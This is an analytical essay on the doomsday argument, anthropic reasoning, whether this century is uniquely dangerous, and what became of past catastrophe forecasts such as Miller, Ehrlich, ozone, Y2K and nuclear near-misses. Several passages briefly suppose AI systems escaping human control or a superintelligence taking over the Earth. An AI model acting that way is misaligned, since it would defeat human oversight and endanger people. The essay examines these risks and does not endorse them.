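There are good reasons not to rely on the figure, however. Gott's rule ignores everything a person might know besides a thing's age. Bostrom imagines a member of a gang that has explosives in a truck and plans to blow up Stonehenge tonight. That person would be foolish to estimate the monument's future from its age. Olum adds that long-lived things are more likely than short-lived ones to be around when somebody looks, which cancels the inference from age. If you find a radioactive nucleus in a laboratory, for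 example, learning its age doesn't help you predict how much longer it will last.

Olum also checked the rule against Broadway shows that opened between 1970 and 1990. For a show that has been open four days, Gott's rule gives a 97.5% chance of closing within the next 156 days, but only about 78% of such shows did. The rule did better on shows that had already run for a long time, because their running times happened to roughly fit the distribution on which the rule is based. We can't check the rule this way for intelligent species, because we have no record of how long they last.

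### The Shooting Room

Leslie invented a game to support the doomsday argument. One person enters a room, and an executioner rolls two dice. If they show a double six, the person dies and the game ends. Otherwise the person leaves safely and nine others come in, then ninety, and after that each group is ten times as large as the one before. The game continues until a double six kills everyone in the room.

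If the game lasts more than one round, exactly 90% of the people who entered are in the last group. Yet each person faces a single roll with a 1 in 36 chance of death. Bartha and Hitchcock (1999), in *The Shooting-Room Paradox and Conditionalizing on Measurably Challenged Sets*, make the puzzle clearer with the example of a player, George, and his mother, Tracy. George is about to hear the dice roll and puts his risk at 1/36. Tracy later hears that he took part and that the game has ended, and it seems reasonable for her to put his risk at 90%. But both already knew that the game would eventually end, so it is hard to see what Tracy has learned.

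Suppose the game has only enough people for ten rounds, a billion in all. In about 75% of such games no double six comes up, and all of them survive. In the other 25% everyone in the last and largest group dies, but many of those games stop early, when few people have entered. Over many games, one entrant in 36 dies. The 90% figure is correct for games that end in a double six, but someone entering the room does not know whether this is one of them.

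In Leslie's version the supply of people is infinite and a double six is certain to come up eventually, so this solution seems unavailable. Bartha and Hitchcock argue instead that nobody can be equally likely to have every place in an infinite queue, because the probabilities must add up to 1 and infinitely many equal ones add up to either zero or infinity. The probabilities must therefore shrink for places far enough back. *The Dice Room, Human Extinction, and Consistency of Bayesian Probability Theory*, a forum post about the same puzzle, observes that the 90% figure instead requires the chance of being in each later group to keep growing tenfold. Bartha and Hitchcock prove that however the probabilities shrink, the right answer is 1/36 for Tracy as well as George.

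They also show how to recover the 90% by giving every place the same infinitely small probability. Being called at all is then such strong evidence of an endless game that George should think there is only a 5/162 chance, about 3%, that it ever stops. If he learns that it has stopped, his chance of having died is 90%. Before he learns that, his chance is 90% of 5/162, which is 1/36 again.

Leslie's room resembles a population that grows until a catastrophe wipes it out. The last generation is the largest, so a large share of all the people who ever live are alive at the end, even if the risk in any given year was always small. Growth produces this large share without making any year more dangerous. Our own situation also bears only a limited resemblance to the room, because the roughly 8 billion people now alive are about 8% of all those born so far, far below 90%, and the number of births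 a year has stopped growing.

A defender of the doomsday argument can reply that everyone in the room knows the odds, whereas nobody knows humanity's odds, and our birth rank might be evidence about them. Leslie himself thought the argument much weaker if the future is truly undetermined, as with perfectly random dice, but Bostrom disagrees. The self-sampling assumption, taken alone, leads people to revise odds even when they know them, and this has become one of the main objections to it.

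### The self-indication assumption

Many critics accept that an early birth rank favours a small total but think the calculation leaves out the evidence from your existence. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is evidence for a large total, because more people means more chances for you to be one of them. You would therefore multiply the probability of each hypothesis by the number of people it implies before considering your rank.

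In the example, the odds on the smaller total start at 1 to 99. The larger total has 1,000 times as many people, so the odds fall to 1 to 99,000. But your rank is 1,000 times as likely if the smaller total is correct, which returns the odds to 1 to 99. The two shifts cancel whatever numbers one chooses, so the estimate of extinction risk again depends only on the evidence about actual dangers.

To defend the self-indication assumption, Olum describes an experiment in which a coin toss decides whether ten or a thousand people from a large pool of volunteers go into numbered rooms. If the experimenter picks volunteers at random, being picked makes the thousand 100 times as likely as the ten, and finding yourself in one of the first ten rooms brings the odds back to even. If the experimenter promised in advance to include you, you learn nothing from being picked, and a low room number should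 make you 99% sure that only ten people are in rooms. Olum thinks that being born is like being picked at random. The experimenter could not have made the promise to everyone in the thousand, and there is no reason to think that any of us had a guaranteed place in the world.

Bostrom objects that a volunteer could have learned that the experimenter had passed them over, but nobody could have learned that they did not exist, so only people who exist can treat themselves as samples. He also imagines physicists in 2100 who have narrowed the search for a final theory to two candidates, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. They are preparing a simple experiment to decide between the two, but a philosopher tells them it is unnecessary because the theory with more observers is already a trillion times more likely. Few people would accept this presumptuous philosopher's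 reasoning, yet it follows from the self-indication assumption. The assumption would also make us certain that the universe contains infinitely many observers if we had given that any chance at all.

Olum accepts the philosopher's conclusion if the two theories were equally likely beforehand, but suggests that theories with enormous universes might deserve lower prior probabilities. The LessWrong post *The Unpresumptuous Philosopher* argues that rejecting the self-indication assumption is just as presumptuous, since it also requires extreme probability shifts in some cases.

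*Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* (2024) gives several such cases. In one, a bomb will destroy the world only if a random number generator picks 47 from 1 to 50, and humanity faces few other dangers. The chance of a 47 is 2%, but if survival would lead to a thousand times as many people, the doomsday calculation raises this to about 95%. In another case, from Bostrom, Adam and Eve resolve to have a child, and through it billions of descendants, unless a wounded deer limps past their cave. By the same reasoning, Adam can expect the deer to appear, because otherwise he would be extremely early in human history.

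A rule that puts the chance of a 47 at 95% is hard to believe, and it directly affects what people should expect to happen next. The presumptuous philosopher's conclusion about cosmology is also hard to believe, but the self-indication assumption doesn't change the odds of a random number generator's output or of a nuclear war. This makes it the more sensible of the two rules for estimating the risk of extinction. Mogensen's *Doomsday rings twice* discusses a related argument, based on how unlikely we are to be among the most important people ever, which Mogensen thinks avoids the original's crucial flaw.

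### Who belongs in the reference class

The doomsday argument also requires choosing a reference class, the group from which you treat yourself as a random draw. Leslie thought that people could choose this class to suit the question. Bostrom shows the problem with this by considering the class of people who know that Crick and Watson discovered the structure of DNA. Even if that class will die out at the same moment as humanity, its members started appearing only in 1953, so a person's rank within it differs from their rank among all humans, and the calculation gives a different probability of extinction by 2100.

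A wider reference class can also change the conclusion. If our descendants become very unlike us, or machines replace us, the argument may show only that creatures of our kind will stop being born fairly soon, which could mean extinction or something much better. Bostrom points out in his primer that if the class includes aliens and there are many civilisations, a second probability shift exactly cancels the doomsday shift.

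Bostrom's solution is to let the reference class vary, so that someone living now need not share a class with everyone who lives later. He thinks the choice of class is partly subjective and that the doomsday argument ultimately fails. *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* calls a class without future people parochial, and one can fairly ask why a class should include someone born in 1900 but not someone born in 2100.

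Radford Neal tried to avoid reference classes in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006). He uses all the evidence a person has except the fact that it is *their* evidence, which leaves the fact that somebody with these memories exists at a birth rank of around 100 billion. This rules out a total number of humans ever born below 100 billion but doesn't change the relative odds of larger totals, so there is no doomsday shift.

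Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, object that Neal's method brings back the presumptuous philosopher problem. With the prior they consider, a woman who had spent her life in a prison cell could infer from her own existence, with 99.9% confidence, that life arises on more than one in a thousand suitable planets. They restore the missing fact, which adds a likelihood proportional to 1/N, where N is the total number of people. They argue that the choice of reference class doesn't affect the conclusions as long as the class is at least as large as the group in question, which would exclude the class of people who know about DNA. Counting the whole genus *Homo* instead of *Homo sapiens* multiplies the likelihood by our species' share of the genus. If that share is fixed, this has no effect on estimates of the genus's total. The choice still matters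 if our successors might outnumber us by an unknown amount, because the share is then not fixed.

Brewer and colleagues' method also has an odd consequence. The last survivor of a catastrophe could number people backwards from the end, find that she was number one, and take this as evidence that few people had lived before her. They accept this, but reply that any statistical method misleads someone with unusual data, and that a real survivor's knowledge of history would outweigh the inference.

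Brewer and colleagues call the shift mild, which is true when the possible totals of people who will ever live are similar in size. If humanity ended a century from now, about 113 billion people would have lived. Reaching 200 billion would take almost eight centuries at present birth rates, and the doomsday argument favours the earlier end over that total by a factor of only 1.8. Someone who initially gave extinction within the century a 10% chance and the 200 billion total a 90% chance would raise the chance of extinction to about 16%. If the alternative were 200 trillion people, the same 10% would rise to 99.5%. Olum thinks it is reasonable to expect something like this second case, in which humanity either dies out fairly soon or spreads through the galaxy and lasts a very long time. To estimate the risk to people now alive, even those who accept the doomsday argument therefore need to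 know how likely such a vast future was before the argument is applied.

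## Whether this century is more dangerous than all others

The philosopher Derek Parfit thought the next few centuries were the most important in history, because he expected humanity to have a vast future if it survived them. *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill, 2020) quotes his 2011 remark that "We live during the hinge of history" and that humanity, if it acts wisely, "will survive its most dangerous and decisive period". In a 2015 talk, Parfit said that there are many ways to end a species that lives on one planet, and the danger would lessen once people had spread beyond it. He offered little other argument. His claim covers several centuries, so it does not single out the people now alive.

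*High risk, low reward* reports that Toby Ord, in his 2020 book *The Precipice*, estimated the risk of existential catastrophe this century at one in six, and the risk from natural causes such as asteroids and supervolcanoes at one in 10,000. On these figures, the total risk is more than 1,600 times the natural risk. Almost two-thirds of the total comes from misaligned AI, while Ord put the risk from climate change at about one in a thousand.

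Holden Karnofsky (2021), in *The Most Important Century*, argues there is a good chance that new technology, most likely AI, will this century create a world in which humans as we know them are no longer the main force in events. Whatever replaces them might then build stable civilisations that fill the galaxy for billions of years, and he finds it very unclear whether this would be good or bad. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, he gives a probability of about two-thirds that AI able to automate scientific progress arrives by 2100, at least a half that humans then lose their central place, and at least a half that a stable galactic civilisation becomes possible. Multiplied together, these come to about one in six, near the bottom of the 15–30% he gives for this being the most important century.

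Ord puts the chance of a disaster at one in six, while Karnofsky estimates the chance that this century settles the long-term future, for better or worse.

### The risk before 1945

Ord's figure for natural risk has much better support than his total. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, worked out how high the natural risk could be, given how long humans have survived. If the rate of extinction is μ per year, the chance of lasting t years is e^(−μt). *Homo sapiens* has lasted at least 200,000 years. At a rate of 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of lasting that long is one in a million, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance is one in ten, so the true rate is probably below that too. The genus *Homo* is about two million years old, so the same one-in-ten test gives a limit of 1 in 870,000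 a year.

Over a century, the three limits come to about 0.7%, 0.11% and 0.011%. Ord's estimate of one in 10,000, or 0.01%, is just below the lowest.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested whether an observation selection effect distorts this record. They supposed that early humans had to pass some further step, such as developing language or science, before anyone could study the past. If that step can happen by chance at any time, then in a very dangerous world the few species that reach it will mostly do so early, and their scientists will find a short record. A long record like ours is therefore still evidence against a high risk. In this model, the bias raises the limits on the risk by less than a factor of two.

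The bias becomes severe only if science could almost never develop in much less than 200,000 years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible, partly because some communities in Africa had art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before these became widespread elsewhere. Evidence from other species also fits the limits. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years, and even a high estimate of the extinction rate for mammals is about 1 in 560,000 a year. Asteroids at least five kilometres wide strike about once every six million years.

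These limits apply only to dangers that have stayed constant or diminished, so they don't cover nuclear weapons or AI. But they do show that even a small man-made risk can make a century more dangerous than those before 1945. If Ord's total were fifty times too high, the corrected figure would be 0.3%, and natural risk is probably below 0.11%. The comparison is slightly uneven because Ord also counts catastrophes that people survive, while the limits cover only extinction.

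We can only roughly estimate the risk of extinction during the Cold War. President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues assume that one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, which makes the risk for 1962 at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their most cautious upper limit on the yearly risk from natural causes. We have no good way to check that assumption. People now alive probably face more danger than people did in 1700, but whether they face more than people did in 1962 depends on two guesses.

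### MacAskill's objection

MacAskill considers the claim that we are among the most influential people who will ever live. If humanity settles even a thousandth of the galaxy's stars, a trillion trillion people may still be born. Before looking at any evidence, your chance of being among the million most influential is then one in a million trillion, roughly the chance of being dealt three royal flushes in a row. If only a hundred trillion people are still to come, the chance is one in 100 million.

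Strong evidence can overcome a low prior. MacAskill measures its strength by the Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Raising a probability from one in 100 million to one in ten takes a Bayes factor of about 10 million. A good randomised trial that just reaches the usual threshold of statistical significance gives a factor of about 3. By comparison, the arguments for a hinge of history are informal and mostly about events that have not happened, and few outside critics have examined them in depth.

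People sometimes rightly believe very improbable things on ordinary evidence. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a chance of about 1 in 10^68, yet you believe the order you see. But if the cards come out in perfect sequence, you suspect nobody shuffled them. MacAskill thinks the belief that we live at the hinge of history should arouse similar suspicion, because bad reasoning is an obvious alternative explanation. People see the importance of their own time more easily than that of other times. For example, more than two thousand years ago, Li Si told the ruler of Qin that his opportunity to unify China was "the one moment in 10,000 ages".

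In his earlier essay, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, MacAskill guessed that people in at least one of the past hundred centuries would have had equally good evidence that theirs was the decisive time. If so, the Bayes factor is at most 100, which raises a prior of 1 in 100,000 only to 1 in 1,000. His final estimate was between 0.1% and 1%, though he said the range felt made-up.

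MacAskill accepts that the present is unusual. If the world economy grew by 2% a year for 10,000 years, it would produce 10^19 times today's output for every atom in the galaxy, so growth this fast has to end. While it lasts, people are more likely than usual to discover whatever technology proves decisive. But he thinks this applies to the next few thousand years in general, not to the present century in particular. He also expects later people to be more influential because they will know more. A well-educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms, and had no sensible way to guess how to improve the distant future. Our descendants may consider us similarly ignorant.

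None of this implies that the risk of catastrophe is low. Ord's one-in-six estimate could be right even if people in a later century, with better knowledge, will be able to do more good with the same resources. People in the most dangerous century might have little influence because they don't know how to reduce the danger, and people in a safe century could have the most influence of all if they permanently set the values of every later society.

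The objection does apply to one argument about AI. Bostrom and Yudkowsky have suggested that the first superintelligence may determine the whole future of civilisation. If that is true and superintelligence is close, we are among the most influential people ever. MacAskill concludes that anyone who finds this too improbable must also reject this account of superintelligence. However, a person could reject that account and still expect AI to cause an existential catastrophe in some less decisive way, or one that people now alive can do little about.

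### Ord's reply and the rule of succession

In the comments on the 2019 essay, Ord agreed that the evidence probably could not overcome a prior as low as MacAskill's, but he thought the prior was wrong. MacAskill treats every person who will ever live as equally likely to be the most influential. Ord thinks the probability should decline over time, because humanity can go extinct or permanently fix its values only once, so if either happens early, it cannot happen later.

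He illustrated this with Laplace's rule of succession. Suppose that an event has the same unknown chance p of happening in every century, and that at the start every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After n centuries without the event, high values of p have become less credible. The chance that it happens in the next century is the average of p weighted by how well each value fits that record:

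∫p(1 − p)ⁿ dp / ∫(1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 2), with both integrals running from 0 to 1.

*Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries, which gives 1/2,002, or 0.05%. Counting from the start of civilisation, about 100 centuries ago, gives 1/102, or 1%. If the count starts in 1945, n is about 0.8 and the answer is roughly 36%.

The right starting point depends on the kind of event. For asteroids the whole record is relevant, but centuries without nuclear weapons or AI provide little evidence about the danger from either. However, starting late leaves almost no record for the rule to use. With no record at all, the rule gives any event a 50% chance, so most of the 36% comes from the initial assumption that a very high risk was as likely as a very low one.

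Ord preferred to count lives instead of centuries. He estimated that about one in twenty of all the people who have ever lived were then alive, so he treated the next century as a twentieth of history so far and got a 5% chance. A different starting assumption, giving more weight to values of p near 0 and 1, reduced this to 2.5%. Both numbers are thousands of times higher than the prior in MacAskill's essay.

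MacAskill objected that the starting point is arbitrary, since one could count from the industrial revolution or from the origin of mammals. He also showed that the rule gives inconsistent answers about who will be the most influential person. If there will only ever be three people, the rule gives them a combined chance of ½ + (½ × ⅓) + (½ × ⅔ × ¼) = ¾, although one of them has to be the most influential. Ord answered that he meant the rule for cases such as extinction, where an event that happens once cannot happen again later, and that he would not apply it to every superlative.

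Ord also acknowledged a weakness in the rule. Its assumptions give only a 1 in 2,001 chance of getting through 2,000 centuries without the event, so someone who had used it at the start would have expected the event long ago.

On the question of danger, Ord's argument is stronger than MacAskill's. MacAskill's calculation assumes that an enormous number of people are still to come. It therefore assumes that humanity survives, so it can't show that extinction is unlikely. As Ord put it, the method "proves too much". But Ord's rule doesn't establish that the danger is high either. It gives 0.05% or 36% depending on where the count begins, and choosing between them requires judging which technologies are dangerous.

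Karnofsky accepts more of the objection. He assumes that humanity will probably launch a galactic civilisation in the next 1,000 centuries, which gives each century about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the decisive one. His estimate for this century is more than a hundred times higher, and he agrees that he must justify the difference. As evidence that the present is special, he points out that the world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history, and that AI research is less than a century old.

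He also summarises a study that adapted the rule of succession to AI, counting from 1956, when research on it began in earnest. The method deliberately left out almost everything about how the research had gone. The study's best guess was a 20% chance of AGI by 2100, with a range of 5–35%. This suggests that nobody should have needed extraordinary evidence to take AGI this century seriously, but it is not evidence about whether AGI would be safe.

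### Mogensen's reply

Mogensen argues in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis* that MacAskill's definition of the hinge of history doesn't capture what Parfit meant, which was a time when humanity's survival is in doubt. On MacAskill's definition, humanity will certainly last long enough to spread through the galaxy, so someone who knew they lived at the hinge of history in this sense would have no reason to worry about extinction this century.

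The definition is easy to repair by requiring only that the *expected* number of future people is astronomical, but then the prior is no longer tiny. Let N be the number of people now alive or still to come, in millions. Your chance of being among the million most influential is the average of 1/N across all possible futures, which can be far larger than 1 divided by the average of N. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the present generation, which Mogensen puts at 7.7 billion people, is the last. N is 7,700 in that future, so it alone adds 0.1 × 1/7,700, or about 1 in 77,000, to your chance. That is more than ten trillion times MacAskill's prior of one in a million trillion.

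The same reasoning applies to danger. If humanity has only a few centuries left, this one has a fair chance of being the most dangerous because there are few others to compare it with. So a low prior for being special is a poor argument against someone who expects a short future. But Mogensen's calculation gives little support to the view that people now alive will decide the fate of a galaxy. Nearly all of the 1 in 77,000 probability comes from a future in which people now alive rank highly only because nobody comes after them.

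Mogensen also doubts the prediction that later people will have more influence. MacAskill's measure of influence covers direct spending but not investment. MacAskill counts time spent recruiting altruists as investment, but seems to count changing a society's values as direct spending, and Mogensen can't find a principle for treating them differently. If the returns to spending and investing have risen together, the historical trend gives no reason to wait.

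### What follows if the risk stays high

Many people who think the present risk is high also think that reducing it is astronomically valuable, because so many people could live in the future. Thorstad argues that believing the risk is high undermines the belief that reducing it is so valuable, unless later centuries are much safer.

His simplest model gives every century of human life the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then

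v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20% per century this comes to four centuries' worth of value, and at 0.1% to nearly a thousand. Suppose people can cut this century's risk by a fraction f without affecting later risk. The gain is only fv. Their chance of preventing extinction is f × r, and what they would save, including the rest of this century, is worth v/r, so r cancels out. Halving this century's risk is therefore worth half a century of human life, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%.

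If people compare equal reductions in percentage points, a high risk makes work to reduce it *less* valuable. Removing one percentage point is worth a twentieth of a century when the risk is 20% and half a century when it is 2%. If the value of each century grows linearly, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth is worth more, but still only half of the present century. Even a 10% cut in the risk of every future century at once would be worth five-ninths of a century.

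The result changes if the danger is temporary. Suppose that the risk is 20% for N centuries and then falls permanently to a lower level, s. The value of cutting this century's risk by a fraction f becomes

fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + fr(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × v(1 − s)/s.

The first term cannot exceed v. The second is the improved chance of reaching safety multiplied by the value of a safe future, and it can be very large if safety comes soon and the remaining risk is tiny. This table gives the value of a 10% cut in this century's risk, measured in centuries of human life at their present value.

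| Risk per century after the danger ends | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only the weekend, it makes sense to do almost anything to survive it. If it lasts all year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left.

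The model measures how much is at stake, and it gives no evidence that the present risk is low or that later risk will stay high. Prevention still matters under the model. With a risk of 20%, a 10% cut is worth a tenth of a century of life for all of humanity, an enormous benefit by any ordinary standard. Thorstad accepts that some work to reduce existential risk may be worth doing for the sake of people alive today.

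A forum post, *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, replies that his conclusion requires near certainty that the risk will never fall close to zero. In the table's most favourable case, the danger lasts two centuries and the later risk is 0.01%. If someone gives this case only a 1% chance and otherwise expects the risk to stay at 20%, the 10% cut is worth about 1.7 centuries, compared with 0.1 if the risk were certain to stay at 20%. Another post, *Extinction risk and longtermism*, quotes Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of lasting a billion years.

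This is a good reply about what people should do, but it does not support the claim that the present generation is uniquely doomed. A 1% chance that the danger is temporary may justify a great deal of effort, even if there is a 99% chance that later generations will be in just as much danger as we are.

### Reasons to expect safer centuries

Those who think the risk is high today usually blame powerful new technology. By itself, this suggests that the risk will keep rising as technology improves. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 paper, predicts that further breakthroughs will make even more devastating weapons possible. To believe in a time of perils, a person needs some reason to think that people will soon get better at controlling such dangers.

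Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser. Ord compares humanity to a young person who may grow more patient and prudent. Better institutions could help by uniting countries or representing future generations. Thorstad thinks such changes are real but far too small. A national government already has reason to protect its citizens from extinction. A world government would have twenty times as many people to protect as a country with 5% of the world's population, and less than seven times as many as India or China, so by this measure its reason to act would be stronger only by the same factor. Astronomical stakes require a much larger fall in risk. Some governments have appointed commissioners to speak for future people, but voters may reject any institution much more patient than they are.

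Thorstad may ask too much of institutions here. A twentyfold increase in concern could reduce risk more than twentyfold, since a world government could end arms races that no single country can end alone. His doubt about how long institutions last is harder to answer, because they or their successors would have to work for millions of years to keep the risk low throughout the vast future that Parfit imagined.

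The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner offers a more precise argument, which Thorstad considers one of the best. As people grow richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives, while survival becomes more valuable because they have more to lose, so they should spend a growing share of their resources on safety. In Aschenbrenner's model, the risk can rise for several centuries and then fall towards zero.

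Thorstad's main objection is that consumption drives the risk in this model, whereas the dangers that worry Ord come from technology. Research meant to improve safety can also create danger. For example, a system for deflecting asteroids could send them towards Earth, and Ord himself opposes developing one. The model also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, but in practice each country would prefer to let others pay for protection that benefits everyone. So the argument shows that a rich and well-organised world could make itself safe, but it doesn't establish whether ours will.

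Settling other planets would protect humanity against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but by Ord's estimates those account for less than a thousandth of the total existential risk. Infected travellers could carry an engineered disease to Mars, and a few colonists would probably not defeat a superintelligence that had taken over the Earth. Settlements many light years apart would be better protected, but people will not build them for many centuries at least. *Space settlement and the time of perils* replies that a long future needs only a minority of settlements to survive, and that some might cut off all contact with the rest. This could explain how the danger eventually ends, but it does little to show that people in the next few centuries will be safer than we are.

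AI could bring a much quicker change. Thorstad notes Bostrom's suggestion that it might end the time of perils by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage the other risks, but he leaves this aside as too large a subject for his paper. This omission is serious because AI is also the largest source of risk in Ord's estimate. If superintelligence either destroys humanity or, under human control, protects it from everything else, then most of the danger comes during one transition. The generation living through it would face a higher hazard rate than anyone before or after, as the doomed-generation claim requires.

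The danger from AI might not come only once. People could keep building new systems, any of which might escape control, and competing countries might each have their own. An authority powerful enough to prevent every other catastrophe could also impose a permanent tyranny, which would itself be an existential catastrophe. The case for a uniquely dangerous century therefore depends on predicting both that the AI transition will happen this century and that the world will be stable and safe if humanity survives it.

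## What became of earlier predictions of catastrophe

Every predicted date for the end of the world that has passed was wrong. Sceptics often cite this record against people who expect a catastrophe from AI. But a predicted disaster can fail to arrive because the forecaster misunderstood its cause, because people acted on the warning, or because they were lucky. Sometimes the disaster arrives but does much less damage than predicted. Only a misunderstanding clearly counts against the forecaster, and it is often hard to tell which explanation is right.

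### Forecasts that got the cause wrong

William Miller, a farmer and Baptist preacher in New York State, calculated that Christ would return in about 1843 and that fire would cleanse the Earth. In the Book of Daniel, a sanctuary is to be cleansed after 2,300 days. Miller took the days to mean years and the sanctuary to mean the Earth, and counted from 457 BC, when a Persian king issued a decree about Jerusalem. After the spring of 1844 passed uneventfully, his followers settled on 22 October of that year. Tens of thousands of people waited, and some left their crops in the fields. Most gave up the belief afterwards, but a few decided the date had been right and the event had taken place in heaven. Their movement became the Seventh-day Adventist Church.

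The failure of Miller's prediction discredits his method, which was unrelated to anything that could destroy the Earth, but it is only weak evidence about forecasts based on physical causes. Ben Landau-Taylor's 2026 survey in Palladium, *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, also distinguishes Christian movements like Miller's from modern fears about technology. The Christians expected a permanent paradise, whereas the idea that technology would destroy civilisation became popular only after the First World War.

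Paul Ehrlich, a biologist at Stanford, based his prediction on physical causes. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), he wrote that the battle to feed humanity was over and that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, whatever anyone did. Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (2023) quotes a deadline he gave soon afterwards: "Sometime in the next 15 years, the end will come." The population has since grown from about three and a half billion to more than eight billion, and while it doubled, agricultural efficiency tripled. The famines of the 1970s, including a severe one in Bangladesh in 1974, killed far fewer people than Ehrlich had predicted.

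Action may have prevented the larger famines, but that would count against Ehrlich, who had said that no crash programme could succeed. Plant breeders had developed wheat and rice that yielded much more grain, and farmers in India and Pakistan were already planting the new wheat when his book appeared. He still maintained afterwards that he had been wrong only about the dates. The mistake also did harm. Pessimists Archive links ideas like his to forced sterilisation in India and the one-child policy in China.

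*The Limits to Growth* (1972) is harder to judge. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built a computer model of population, industry, food, resources and pollution. The team concluded that if growth continued unchanged, it would reach its limits within a hundred years, and that population and industrial output would probably then fall suddenly. That deadline is 2072, so the main forecast has not failed yet.

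Some of the book's figures can be checked sooner. If consumption kept growing at the same rate, known copper reserves would last 21 years, or 48 years if they turned out to be five times larger. Both periods have passed, and mines still produce copper. Reserves include only the ore that companies have found and can profitably extract, and companies look for more as prices rise. Palladium reports that food, metals and fossil fuels are far more abundant today than when such forecasts appeared.

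The book's other main concern was pollution. Palladium credits the normal operation of industry with solving that problem, but it also reports that most wealthy countries made the necessary equipment compulsory during the 1970s. The air and rivers became cleaner partly because governments responded to public complaints.

### Harm that people prevented

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators, would rise into the stratosphere and destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, a much greater loss than anyone had predicted. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut CFC production, manufacturers found substitutes, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering. In 2009 Paul Newman and colleagues at NASA simulated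 a world in which CFC production had kept growing, and found that it would have lost two-thirds of its ozone by 2065.

Nobody can observe what would have happened if governments had done nothing, so a claim that action prevented a disaster always depends on some kind of model. The claim is strong for ozone because scientists measured the damage and traced it to CFCs while it was still limited.

The year 2000 computer bug is a more disputed example. Many programs stored only the last two digits of the year and could treat 2000 as 1900. The most alarming forecasts were that aeroplanes would fall from the sky and nuclear missiles would launch themselves on 1 January. Programmers had been working on the problem for years before the public became worried, and governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs. Russia and the United States cooperated to prevent a false warning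 of nuclear attack. The failures that occurred were small. For example, a video shop in New York State charged a customer $91,250 for a tape that its computer listed as a hundred years overdue.

Repairing the millennium bug probably prevented a great deal of disruption, although the predictions of falling aeroplanes were exaggerated. Some people concluded that the danger had been imaginary, partly because countries that had spent little on repairs also had few problems. But those countries often had fewer computers or had bought them later, and much of their software came from American companies that had already fixed it. Engineers could confirm that the bug was real by setting a computer's clock to a minute before midnight on 31 December 1999 and seeing what broke, but nobody has a comparably safe way to test whether a superintelligence would kill everyone.

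### Nuclear war and luck

In 1960 the British novelist and scientist C. P. Snow called it a "certainty" that, if the arms race continued and accelerated, a nuclear bomb would go off within ten years at most (Mueller, 2010, *Atomic Obsession*). The forecast was wrong even with this condition. The agreements that the superpowers signed after the Cuban missile crisis did nothing to reduce their arsenals, which kept growing, yet no bomb went off except in tests.

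Other distinguished thinkers made predictions like Snow's. In 1951 Bertrand Russell wrote that, unless something quite unforeseeable happened, the century would end in one of three ways: human life would be extinct, civilisation would have collapsed into barbarism, or a single government would rule the world. None of these happened. The manifesto he presented in 1955 set no deadline and has held up better. In 1979 the political scientist Hans Morgenthau wrote that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards a strategic nuclear war and that he did not believe anything could prevent it.

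Mueller (2018), a political scientist who has collected many such forecasts, concludes, "Either we are the luckiest people in history or the risks have been overstated." He believes the risks have been overstated. In his view, leaders on both sides remembered the Second World War and had no wish to repeat it, and the Soviet Union never seriously considered attacking the United States or Western Europe, so avoiding war took little luck.

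A war could also have started by mistake. On the night of 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet submarine B-59, which carried one nuclear torpedo, surfaced to charge its batteries. American aircraft flew 20 or 30 metres overhead, shone searchlights, dropped depth charges and fired cannon nearby. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought that war had begun. According to the National Security Archive (2022), he ordered an urgent dive and called for the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the stairway down. Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, was still on the conning tower. He saw that the Americans were signalling rather than attacking, called Savitsky back and calmed him, and the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

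Parts of this account are uncertain because the men who reported the order to prepare the torpedo had not witnessed the exchange on the tower, and Arkhipov avoided the subject in his only known public account. Nobody knows whether the crew would have fired or how Kennedy would have responded. But if the account is broadly right, Savitsky came close to using a nuclear weapon without wanting a war, and Mueller's evidence about Soviet intentions does not address that danger.

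On 26 September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that five missiles had been launched from the United States. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, as the National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov* recounts. He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and he distrusted the satellites that had raised the alarm. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* adds that the more reliable ground-based radar showed nothing unusual. Petrov's superiors would have decided whether to retaliate, so his judgement was not the only protection against war.

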